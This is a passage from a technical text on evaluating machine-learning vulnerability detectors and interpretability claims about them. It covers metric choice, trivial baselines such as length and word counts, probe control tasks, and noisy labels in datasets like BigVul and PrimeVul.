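When a test set has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, a model that always gives the same answer is 50 percent accurate, so accuracy becomes meaningful. Recall and F1 still depend heavily on the model's bias toward one answer.

Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 564 vulnerable functions and their 564 fixed versions, with two worked examples in the prompt. Their results give these rates:

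| | Recall | True negative rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 26.6% | 51.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.5% | 83.5% | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| Always "vulnerable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 66.7% |

GPT-4's F1 score is more than twice GPT-3.5's, but their accuracy is almost identical. Nearly all of the gap in F1 comes from a difference in answer bias, since GPT-4 called 75 percent of the functions vulnerable and GPT-3.5 called 18 percent vulnerable. GPT-4's 77 percent recall, reported alone, would make it seem like a useful detector, but it also flagged 73 percent of the safe functions.

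Balancing also makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of vulnerable functions and 30 percent of safe ones. Its precision is 70 percent on a balanced set. With 36 safe functions for every vulnerable one, as in the PrimeVul test split, precision drops to 6 percent and MCC from 0.40 to 0.14. Balanced accuracy stays at 70 percent.

The best metric depends on the question. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC because it is high only when the model does well on both classes and most of its positive answers and most of its negative answers are right. They concede that the prevalence in a test set is often arbitrary, and that when it is, metrics that depend on it don't describe the classifier itself. A circuit study tests whether a model's answers depend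 on the presence of a flaw, and the two class rates measure that directly. Someone deciding whether to use the model on real code needs to know its precision at the prevalence of flaws in that code.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier that outputs a number needs a threshold above which the answer counts as "vulnerable". When a language model must choose between "vulnerable" and "safe", it picks the word with the higher logit, so its threshold is a logit difference of zero.

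Suppose the scores of safe functions follow a normal distribution with an average of 0, those of vulnerable functions follow one with an average of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On a balanced test set, three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Recall | True negative rate | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 16% | 57% | 69% | 0.24 | 0.76 |
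| 0.5 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 16% | 98% | 57% | 27% | 0.24 | 0.76 |

AUROC stays the same when the threshold changes because it depends only on how the scores rank the functions. F1 is 69 percent at thresholds of both −1 and 0.5, although the model flags 84 percent of safe functions at −1 and 31 percent at 0.5.

Ablating a component can also have the same effect as raising the threshold, if the component adds the same amount to the logit of "vulnerable" on every input. A shift of three units would cut recall from 98 to 16 percent. AUROC would not change, because the component doesn't help separate vulnerable functions from safe ones.

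Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 also pushes models toward answering "vulnerable". Lipton and colleagues show that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half of the best achievable F1, so it cannot exceed 0.5. If a model gives every function in a balanced set a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is 0.667 and the threshold is 0.333, so the model flags every function. The threshold should be tuned on separate data, because tuning it on the test set inflates the score.

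AUROC can't replace the class rates because it measures how well the model ranks the functions, not how it answers. A model that always answers "vulnerable" can have an AUROC well above 0.5 if its logit difference tends to be larger for vulnerable functions.

Some researchers prefer AUPRC when one class is rare, and Chicco and Jurman recommend giving it more weight than AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that AUPRC is not generally better in that situation and can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. AUPRC's floor also changes with prevalence, so 0.14 could be six times the floor on one dataset and below it on another.

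### How many functions are enough?

A score from a limited number of functions is an estimate. If a model gets a share *a* of n independent test items right, an approximate 95 percent interval for its accuracy is

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

Al Atiiq and colleagues used 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable. At an accuracy near 50 percent, the interval is ± 4.5 points, so a model that guesses will usually score between 45.5 and 54.5 percent. The rate for each class is based on only 236 functions, so its interval can be as wide as ± 6.4 points. The formula fails when accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. For a model that gets all 472 right, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 99.2 to 100 percent.

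A study needs about 780 items to have an 80 percent chance of telling 55 percent accuracy from 50 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 1,050 for a 90 percent chance. With 472 items, it would miss the difference roughly four times in ten. About 385 items are too few, even though they give a confidence interval of ± 5 points, because a model whose true accuracy is 55 percent will score below 55 percent about half the time, and the interval will then include 50 percent.

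On imbalanced data, the size of the smaller class limits how precisely a study can measure recall. Weissberg and colleagues ran the GPT models on samples of 2,000 functions. At a prevalence of 2.33 percent, each sample contains about 47 vulnerable functions. If a model flagged half of them, its measured recall would be 50 percent, with a margin of error of ±14 points.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. A function and its fixed version are nearly identical, so a model often gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right. This makes accuracy on such pairs less variable than accuracy on unrelated functions. For GPT-4's 51.7 percent, treating all 1,128 answers as independent gives an interval of ± 2.9 points, which includes 50 percent. The interval shrinks to ± 1.1 points when each pair is treated as one unit, and then excludes 50 percent. GPT-4 was therefore probably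 a little better than guessing on these functions. Having several functions from the same project can instead make the true interval wider than the one the formula gives, in which case researchers should resample whole projects.

### What a circuit paper should print

A paper that claims a circuit for a two-way classification should report the number of test items, the prevalence, and the model's recall and true negative rate with an interval for each. Beside every metric it uses, it should also report the score a model would get by always giving the better of the two answers. This score is easy to compute because it depends only on the prevalence.

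As Chicco and colleagues point out, the number of items, the prevalence and the two class rates are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix:

- TP = N × p × recall
- FN = N × p × (1 − recall)
- TN = N × (1 − p) × true negative rate
- FP = N × (1 − p) × (1 − true negative rate)

Readers can then calculate any other metric in the table of formulas except AUROC, which needs the underlying scores.

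For the UniXcoder trained on PrimeVul, the paper would report that the test set has 25,911 functions, of which 2.7 percent are vulnerable, and that the model has a recall of 16.0 ± 2.7 percent and a true negative rate of 99.1 ± 0.1 percent. It would give the model's accuracy of 96.9 percent next to the 97.3 percent that a model would get by always answering "safe". These figures have to come from the full test set, before the researchers discard any functions that the model got wrong.

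## Can a much simpler classifier do as well?

A constant classifier shows what a model can score without reading its input. Most models score higher, but they may do so by using surface features, such as the length of a function. To find out how high a model could score this way, researchers can train a *trivial classifier*, a simple rule or small model that sees only surface features, on the same data. If the trivial classifier scores as high as the original model, that score is no evidence that the original model detects flaws, because surface features alone are enough to reach it.

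This only works if the trivial classifier can't detect the flaw. A classifier that uses only a function's length clearly can't, but word counts are a less clear case. The patched version of `greet` contains the words `if`, `sizeof` and `return`, which the vulnerable version lacks, so word counts can reveal that someone added a check, but not where. If the check came after `memcpy` instead of before it, the function would have the same word counts but would be vulnerable again.

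Beating a trivial classifier doesn't show that the behavior is real, because the model may have found a different shortcut, such as the naming habits of a particular project.

### Word counts instead of code

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They examined VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities, on 39,757 code snippets, 26 percent of them vulnerable. When they read a random sample, they noticed that some buffer sizes appeared almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of 116 character arrays of size 32 were in safe snippets.

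They then trained a linear classifier whose only input was which sequences of up to three tokens a snippet contained. With both classifiers set to flag 2.9 percent of safe snippets, the linear classifier found 96.3 percent of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker found 81.8 percent. The linear classifier was also 18 times smaller. The odd buffer sizes can't explain much of this, since the three most lopsided ones occur only 242 times in total. VulDeePecker's main advantage was that it could process a whole snippet in order, and the comparison shows that a high score on this dataset didn't require that ability.

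Arp and colleagues found the same problem outside source code when they tested a network intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet. A rule based only on the number of packets in a ten-second window caught 99.6 percent of the malicious packets at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for the detector.

Risse and colleagues later ran a similar test on three popular vulnerability datasets. They counted how often each word appeared in each function, ignored word order, and trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Training and evaluation took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its results with the best published scores and with the score from always giving the same answer, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

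| Dataset and metric | Best constant answer | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 8.6% | 86% | 96.5% |
| Devign, F1 | 64.8% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Devign, accuracy | 52.1% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 10.2% | 11.1% | 48.3% |

On BigVul, a classifier based on word counts closes almost 90 percent of the gap between a constant answer and the best model. The F1 scores on Devign are weak evidence, though they look just as bad for the best model, because always answering "vulnerable" would score higher than the word-count classifier. Accuracy is more useful there, and by accuracy the classifier closes about 70 percent of the gap.

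On DiverseVul, by contrast, word counts do barely better than a constant answer, so they can't account for the best model's 48.3 percent. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may contain fewer exploitable features, but say the result isn't definitive proof. The best model could be using a shortcut that word counts don't capture. The word-count classifier may also have ranked the functions better than its F1 reflects.

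Risse and colleagues showed that a classifier can exploit the datasets without detecting vulnerabilities, but they state that they did not prove that published models rely on such features. In their discussion, however, they call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the models' good results. This stronger claim depends on their separate finding that a function's text rarely contains enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. The word-count experiment supports the stronger claim for BigVul and partly for Devign, but not for DiverseVul.

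### Twenty-three code metrics

Weissberg and colleagues used even less information, reducing each function in PrimeVul to 23 numbers that describe its syntax. Twelve are measures of complexity, such as the number of loops, local variables and return statements. Five count possible signs of poor design, such as `goto` statements. Three count memory operations, and three describe the size and shape of the syntax tree, a diagram of how the code's parts nest.

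An automated search then ran for ten minutes, choosing and combining standard classifiers. Weissberg and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times and compared the results with those of five fine-tuned language models. The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 (%) | AUPRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.32 ± 0.59 | 13.80 ± 0.82 |
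| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 ± 1.43 | 13.32 ± 1.22 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 ± 1.17 | 13.38 ± 0.68 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.57 ± 0.54 | 13.22 ± 0.30 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 ± 1.23 | 11.68 ± 0.82 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.09 ± 0.41 | 12.46 ± 0.40 |

The code metrics did as well as the best language model, and a single metric did nearly as well as all 23. A classifier that used only the number of local variables had an F1 of at least 18.3 percent, which is more than 90 percent of the full set's F1 and higher than StarCoder 2's. Eight metrics each reached more than 75 percent of the full set's F1 on their own. Leaving out any one of the 23 made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on any single metric. It probably reflects something that many of the metrics share, and the obvious candidate is the size of the function.

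All these scores are low, but well above the 4.55 percent that always answering "vulnerable" would score. The language models had therefore learned something about which functions are labeled "vulnerable". Weissberg and colleagues suspected that the models had learned roughly what the metrics measure, and ran four tests of this.

They first checked whether the models had access to the same information by using linear regression to predict the logarithm of each metric from the activations just before a model's final classification step. For the number of nodes in the syntax tree, the regression explained 91 percent of the variation using UniXcoder's activations, 86 percent using PDBERT's and 80 percent using CodeGen 2.5's. This is a weak test, because any competent model of code probably represents the size of a function somewhere, whether or not it uses that information to find flaws.

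Next, they gave the models the metrics as extra inputs and retrained the final classification step. F1 changed by less than 0.14 points on average, which is less than the difference between two training runs of the same model. This is better evidence of overlap, because if UniXcoder and the metrics had captured different, equally useful information, a classifier using both should have done better than either.

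In the third test, all five models' predictions correlated with the metrics, most strongly with those that the activations represented well. But some correlation is unavoidable because vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer, so even a perfect detector's predictions would correlate with length.

For the last test, Weissberg and colleagues looked at what happened when the code changed. They took the commits (recorded code changes) immediately before and after each function's version in the dataset and applied them to it. They then fitted a linear regression that predicted the change in a model's output, Δy, from the changes in the 23 metrics. If Δs is the predicted change, the share of variation it explains is

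R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − average Δy)²

R² was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, but close to 0 for the two models with about 7 billion parameters. Weissberg and colleagues describe the first three results as evidence of a causal effect. That seems too strong, because a real commit changes a function's meaning along with its metrics. A commit that adds a bounds check also adds a branch, and a model could respond to either. They acknowledge that such a hidden variable could make the metrics look more important than they are. Even if the whole effect were causal, the metrics would leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

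The result for the larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, is harder to interpret. Weissberg and colleagues think these models probably use other simple features that the 23 metrics miss, since a deeper analysis of the code should have produced better scores. This is plausible but untested. The study shows that a simple classifier does as well as these two models, but it doesn't show that they work the same way.

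### Why equal scores don't prove equal methods

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and disagree on most of the test set. Suppose a model and a trivial classifier each get 70 percent of 400 functions right, with the same accuracy on vulnerable and safe code. Each makes 120 errors, and how often they agree depends on how many of those errors fall on the same functions.

| | Same answer | Errors in common | Cohen's kappa |
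|---|---|---|---|
| Errors never coincide | 160 of 400 | 0 of 120 | −0.20 |
| Errors are independent | 232 of 400 | 36 of 120 | 0.16 |
| Errors always coincide | 400 of 400 | 120 of 120 | 1.00 |

Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus that chance agreement. Chance agreement is 50 percent here because each classifier labels half of the functions as vulnerable.

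Comparing the model's answers with the trivial classifier's item by item requires only the two lists of predictions. The errors matter most, because two accurate classifiers will agree on most items simply by being right, but they have less reason to make the same mistakes unless they use similar information. Shared errors aren't conclusive, since two genuine detectors would both appear wrong on a mislabeled function. Agreement between two training runs of the same model is a useful baseline. If the trivial classifier agrees with the model almost as often as a second run does, a deeper mechanism would explain little more about the model's answers.

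Equal scores can also result from a ceiling in the test. If the labels contain many errors or the code leaves out necessary context, a model that understands the code well will still get a low score, perhaps no higher than that of a rule based only on length. Weissberg and colleagues concede that code metrics look good partly because their benchmark omits context that a stronger model could use. Such a benchmark can't show whether the model has the ability, but a better one might.

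How the model learned the task also matters. A trivial classifier and a fine-tuned model both learn from thousands of labeled examples in the dataset, so they have the same opportunity to pick up its quirks. A prompted model usually gets few labeled examples or none, so GPT-4o's F1 of 5.31 percent, against 20.32 percent for the code metrics, doesn't show that GPT-4o uses surface features. If a prompted model did match the metrics, a quirk of that dataset would be a less likely explanation, unless the dataset was in the model's training data.

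### Removing the effect of length

If length is the suspected shortcut, researchers can compare vulnerable functions only with safe functions of similar length. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for PrimeVul in *Mitigating fix reversal*. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27 percent of functions with fewer than 80 tokens are vulnerable, compared with 9.38 percent of those with more than 660.

They measured AUROC both in the usual way and with length matching. The matched version pairs each vulnerable function with safe ones within about 5 percent of its length, and averages the results over five length ranges. The bag of words in the table is a logistic regression on weighted counts of names and symbols. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are fine-tuned language models.

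| Classifier | AUROC | Length-matched AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.813 | 0.502 | 15.3% | 31.7% |
| Bag of words | 0.848 | 0.647 | 21.4% | 35.3% |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 | 18.1% | 29.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.834 | 0.710 | 18.3% | 28.8% |

Without matching, the bag of words beats both language models on all three ordinary metrics, and a classifier that uses only length comes close to them on AUROC. Matching reduces the length classifier to chance, as it should, and puts the language models ahead of the bag of words. The language models therefore use some information beyond length, and GraphCodeBERT seems to use some beyond word counts. CodeBERT's lead over the bag of words is only 0.023, which may be noise with 695 vulnerable functions in the test set.

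Length can be a legitimate clue. Longer functions offer more opportunities for mistakes, so someone deciding which code to review first could reasonably start with them. Arp and colleagues make the general point that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, so researchers should define the objective in advance. They should include length in a model meant to rank functions by risk, but they have to rule it out as an explanation before claiming that a circuit recognizes flaws.

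Researchers can also remove length from the activations before looking for a mechanism. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates vulnerable from patched code, in a dataset where vulnerable code is 20 percent longer on average. For each layer, the paper fits a regression that predicts the activations from length, subtracts the prediction, and recomputes the direction from what is left. If the new direction is similar to the original, length doesn't fully explain the original.

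Regressing out length uses all of the data, whereas matching discards functions that have no counterpart of similar length. But regression removes only the relationships it can fit, so if activations depend on the logarithm of length and the regression assumes a straight line, some of the effect of length will remain. If long functions do contain more flaws, subtracting everything that length predicts may also remove some of the model's information about flaws. Neither method controls for features that the researcher didn't think of, such as the source project.

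### Changing only the suspected feature

A counterfactual edit changes one property of an input and leaves the rest alone, which gives more direct evidence than any comparison of existing functions. Bian and colleagues took 133 vulnerable functions that had become longer when fixed, and inserted irrelevant comments into the vulnerable versions where the fix would go. They took the comments from other functions and excluded any that mentioned topics such as errors, bounds or safety. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the functions remained just as vulnerable.

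Before the edit, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed version in only 12 percent of the pairs. This rose to 83 percent when the comments made both versions equally long, and to 91 percent with twice as many comments. When the researchers added the same comments to both versions, the fixed version still scored higher in most pairs. The change therefore came from the difference in length, not from the presence of comments.

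The type of padding also mattered. Bian and colleagues tried generated comments, unused variables and comments made only of hyphens. Every type raised CodeBERT's score for the same vulnerable function in at least 85 percent of cases, which is strong evidence that the model responds to added text. But at equal length, the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scored higher ranged from 28 percent with hyphens to 83 percent with real comments. So the experiment doesn't settle how well CodeBERT recognizes the flaw when length is equal.

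Edits like these are also somewhat artificial, because programmers don't usually add a block of irrelevant comments at the site of a bug. The real commits in the study by Weissberg and colleagues look natural but change many things at once. Using both kinds of edit would help, because they have different weaknesses.

The same approach can test for reliance on word counts. Moving the check in `greet` below `memcpy` makes the function vulnerable without changing its length or its words. A model that scores both versions the same can't be using the order of the two operations, which determines whether the function is safe.

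### Control tasks for probes

Probes need the same scrutiny because they are also classifiers and can learn a task from simple information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a run". The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word appears, so "run" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

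Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags, so memorized words could account for much of its 97.3 percent accuracy. The linear probe can memorize much less, so its 97.2 percent is better evidence that the information is easy to read from the activations.

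Selectivity can also reveal differences between layers that accuracy barely shows. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had a selectivity of 31.4, compared with 20.6 on an untrained version of the network. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 96.6 and 96.3 percent, and slightly higher on ELMo's first layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained second layer and must have used something the network had learned.

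Later papers criticized control tasks. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), they are too unlike real language because each word always gets the same label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The ideal probe for such a task memorizes the vocabulary. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomized model. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that words are easy to identify in that layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes scoring probes by how compactly they encode the labels, which doesn't require tuning for selectivity.

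These objections limit what a selectivity score can show, but they don't remove the need for a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents control tasks as a way to provide one. It describes them as assigning random labels to inputs, which leaves out a detail that matters for vulnerability detection. If every function gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorizes will help it on new functions. Such a test can expose leaks between the training and test sets, but it can't measure memorization.

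A useful control task needs labels that a probe could learn from a surface feature. One option is to give each software project a random label and test the probe on new functions from the same projects. Suppose a probe detects vulnerable functions with 78 percent accuracy and predicts the random project labels with 74 percent accuracy. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 4 points. The probe can easily identify projects, which could explain much of its 78 percent accuracy if some projects have more vulnerable functions than others. If it predicted the project labels with only 52 percent accuracy, selectivity would be 26 points and this explanation would be much less likely.

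Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show why probes also need trivial baselines. They trained linear probes on the activations of 67 models to identify the vulnerable function in pairs of vulnerable and patched versions. The training and test functions came from different projects. Depending on the model, the probes were right for 76 to 83 percent of the pairs, while probes trained on shuffled labels were right for 42 to 50 percent. But the patched version was longer in 87.5 percent of the pairs, so choosing the shorter function beat every probe.

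On 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5 percent, the median probe was still right 78 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a classifier that used weighted word counts. Neither length nor word counts therefore fully explained the probes' accuracy. But on 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, the median fell to 55 percent. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes depend on code that patches add. A probe that detects typical added checks would produce this pattern even if it couldn't distinguish sufficient checks from insufficient ones.

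### Which trivial classifiers to run

A study should start with the baseline that needs the least compute and try the others in turn until one matches the model or none are left. All of these baselines run on an ordinary computer.

| Step | Classifier | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant answer | Only the prevalence |
| 2 | Length rule | Number of tokens |
| 3 | Source rule | Project or original dataset |
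| 4 | Classifier on code metrics | Size, nesting, loops, variables |
| 5 | Classifier on word counts | Which words occur and how often |
| 6 | Linear classifier on three-token sequences | Words and their immediate neighbors |

A rule that predicts the label from the source dataset alone is easy to forget. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to detect vulnerabilities and tests it on functions from three older datasets. The paper also evaluates a length rule and a logistic regression that uses only a function's length and source dataset. If the share of vulnerable functions differs between the datasets, a classifier can beat a constant answer just by recognizing the source.

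*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) gives a simple recipe for the fourth and fifth steps. The recipe removes comments from the code, then computes five metrics: the number of non-blank lines, the number of tokens, the deepest level of nested braces, the number of parameters and an estimate of the number of paths through the code. A program can compute all five by scanning the text, without building a syntax tree. The recipe then trains a logistic regression on the metrics, on weighted word counts, or on both, giving vulnerable functions extra weight because they are rare.

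The baselines must use the same training data, test set and procedure for choosing a threshold as the model. If the study makes a claim about activations, it should compare the probe with the same baselines and add a randomized network and a control task.

When a trivial classifier comes close to the model, the next step is to compare their errors, match the functions on the feature involved and edit that feature directly. A paper should report the best baseline beside the model's score even if no trivial classifier comes close. On PrimeVul, for example, CodeBERT has an AUROC of 0.836 and the bag of words has 0.848. When the functions are matched on length, CodeBERT has 0.670 and the bag of words has 0.647.

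## How is the right answer known?

Every score so far, including those of the trivial classifiers, measures how often a classifier agrees with the labels. In vulnerability datasets, these labels are inferred from past fixes. If that inference is often wrong, a high score may show only that a model has learned the rule used to assign the labels.

### From a patch to a label

To build a dataset, researchers look for commits (recorded code changes) that fixed a security flaw and label the earlier version of every function the commit changed "vulnerable". BigVul found these commits through links in a public catalog of known flaws, while Devign searched commit messages for security-related words. The "safe" class consists mostly of functions that nobody has connected to a flaw. In BigVul, these are the unchanged functions in the files that the commit edited.

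The labels will be wrong if the commit didn't fix a security flaw, but they can also be wrong if it did. Suppose the fix for `greet` adds a parameter for the size of the buffer. Every function that calls `greet` must then pass the size, so the commit changes all of them and they are all labeled vulnerable, although only `greet` had a flaw. Risse and colleagues call this a structural change. The same commit might also tidy the spacing in some other function, and this unrelated change would get that function labeled vulnerable too.

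To measure how often this happens, Risse and colleagues drew 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each of three datasets. Two security researchers independently read the patch for every function, and the vulnerability report if there was one. They agreed on 82 percent of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

| Of 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
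| Truly vulnerable | 39 | 47 | 65 |
| Wrong commit | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Structural change | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Unrelated change | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| No decision | 0 | 3 | 0 |

About half of the labels were wrong. The main problem was wrong commits in Devign, where the search relied on commit messages alone, and structural changes in the other two.

One flaw can produce several labels. A commit to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and the BigVul dataset labels all four "vulnerable". *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that only one of the changes affected what the program does, while the other three added debugging messages.

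### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have checked some of the same datasets and reached very different figures. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) examined 70 "vulnerable" functions from each of four datasets and found that 20 to 71 percent of the labels were wrong in the three that used real code. D2A, whose labels come from the warnings of an automatic code checker, had the highest error rate. Ding and colleagues had three people examine 50 functions per dataset and took a majority vote.

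| Labels judged correct | Croft and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% |
| DiverseVul | not tested | 65% | 60% |
| D2A | 29% | not tested | not tested |

(Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from the makers of DiverseVul.)

Samples this small have a margin of error of about 10 points, far too little to explain a range of 24 to 80 percent for Devign. Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted as a correct label. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, and they tentatively accepted ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls a vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that caused the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected functions when the flaw was spread across several,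 because no single function could then be called vulnerable.

Another explanation, offered by Risse and colleagues, can't be right. They suggest that Croft and colleagues measured the accuracy of all labels, including the "safe" ones, but Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labeled "vulnerable".

A stricter definition suits a circuit study better. If the claim is that a model recognizes flaws in code, a function that changed only because a neighboring function did has no flaw for the model to recognize.

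"Safe" labels are harder to check because running a program can prove that it has a flaw but not that it has none. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues note in *Direction for Detection* that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is free of vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues found identical functions in BigVul with opposite labels, because the dataset's makers had collected one copy before anyone knew about the flaw.

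Better rules for assigning labels help. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues labeled a function vulnerable if it was the only one the fix changed, or if the experts' description in the public catalog identified it. In their samples, 86 percent of the labels from the first rule and 92 percent from the second were correct.

### Checking labels by running the code

Zhang and Chen used experiments instead of human judgment, which let them test all 35,849 functions labeled "vulnerable" in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.0 reconstructed each program as it was before the fix and tried to trigger the suspected flaw, using tools that detect errors such as invalid memory access. When an attempt succeeded, the agent repeated it on the fixed version.

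To confirm a label, the agent had to observe a defect and trace it to the labeled function. To reject a label, the agent had to show that the disputed code had run without triggering a defect, that its tools could have detected the flaw, and that something in the source code explained why the function was not at fault. If the evidence met neither standard, the label stayed undecided.

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul |
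|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as vulnerable | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% |
| Corrected to safe | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| Tested but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% |
| Not successfully tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Zhang and Chen then reviewed 581 of the decisions without knowing what the agent had concluded. Depending on the dataset, they supported 90 to 92 percent of the confirmations and 93 to 99 percent of the corrections. The agent also agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of the 92 BigVul functions that both had decided. Cohen's kappa was 0.55, the same as for Risse and colleagues compared with Croft and colleagues.

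In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent confirmed as vulnerable a function that Risse and colleagues had called secure. The agent accepted any security defect that it could trace to the function, even if it wasn't the one the patch was meant to fix. A confirmation doesn't show that an attacker could reach the defect in practice. The audit cost about $60,000 in total and took the agent 20 minutes per function, so researchers could afford to check a circuit study's few hundred functions this way.

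### What would a perfect detector score?

Wrong labels limit the score of a detector that is always right. Suppose a share *a* of the "vulnerable" labels are correct and all the "safe" labels are. A perfect detector flags only the truly vulnerable functions. Everything it flags has a "vulnerable" label, so its precision is 1. But it leaves out the mislabeled functions, so its recall is only *a*, and

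F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

With a = 0.39, as in the BigVul sample, the result is 0.78/1.39, or 56 percent. The ranges in the table reflect the uncertainty from sampling 100 functions.

| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels | F1 of a perfect detector | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39% | 56% (46 to 66) | 96.5% |
| Devign | 47% | 64% (55 to 72) | 67.9% |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 79% (71 to 85) | 48.3% |

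The best published model for BigVul therefore scores 40 points higher than a perfect detector would. An F1 of 96.5 percent requires both recall and precision of at least 93 percent. With that recall, even if the model flagged every truly vulnerable function, it must also have flagged at least 89 percent of the functions wrongly labeled "vulnerable". With that precision, it must rarely have flagged functions labeled "safe". So it learned to distinguish the functions that security commits change from those they leave alone, or something closely related. Recognizing functions from its training data could have contributed.

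The argument assumes that the 100 sampled functions resemble the functions in the model's test set. It also assumes that the "safe" labels are right, but errors there would strengthen the conclusion. If 1 percent of BigVul's "safe" functions were vulnerable, the perfect detector would flag them too, and its F1 would fall to 49 percent. A more generous definition of "vulnerable" raises the limit, but not enough to change the conclusion. The limit is 70 percent with the label accuracy that Croft and colleagues found, and 72 percent if every undecided or untested function in the VulValidate audit was truly vulnerable.

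This limit applies only to a detector that makes no mistakes. A detector that also flags many functions without flaws can score higher, because some of those functions are wrongly labeled vulnerable. On Devign, always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 64.8 percent, slightly more than a perfect detector would get. A score above the limit therefore depends on mislabeled functions, but the model may still recognize some flaws. We can conclude little from this about Devign, where the best model's score is within the uncertainty of the limit, and nothing about DiverseVul.

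The VulValidate audit confirmed 92.2 percent of PrimeVul's labels, which limits a perfect detector's F1 to 96 percent. Wrong "vulnerable" labels therefore can't explain why the fine-tuned models in earlier sections reached an F1 of only about 21 percent. On a balanced test set, a perfect detector's accuracy is (1 + a)/2, where a is the fraction of "vulnerable" labels that are correct. This gives 96 percent with PrimeVul's labels but only 70 percent with BigVul's.

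### Models tested on corrected labels

Zhang and Chen tested how changing the labels affects five detectors. They trained each detector on the original labels, tested it on both the original and the corrected labels, and then retrained it on the corrected ones.

| F1 on BigVul | Original labels | Corrected test labels | Retrained on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.5% |
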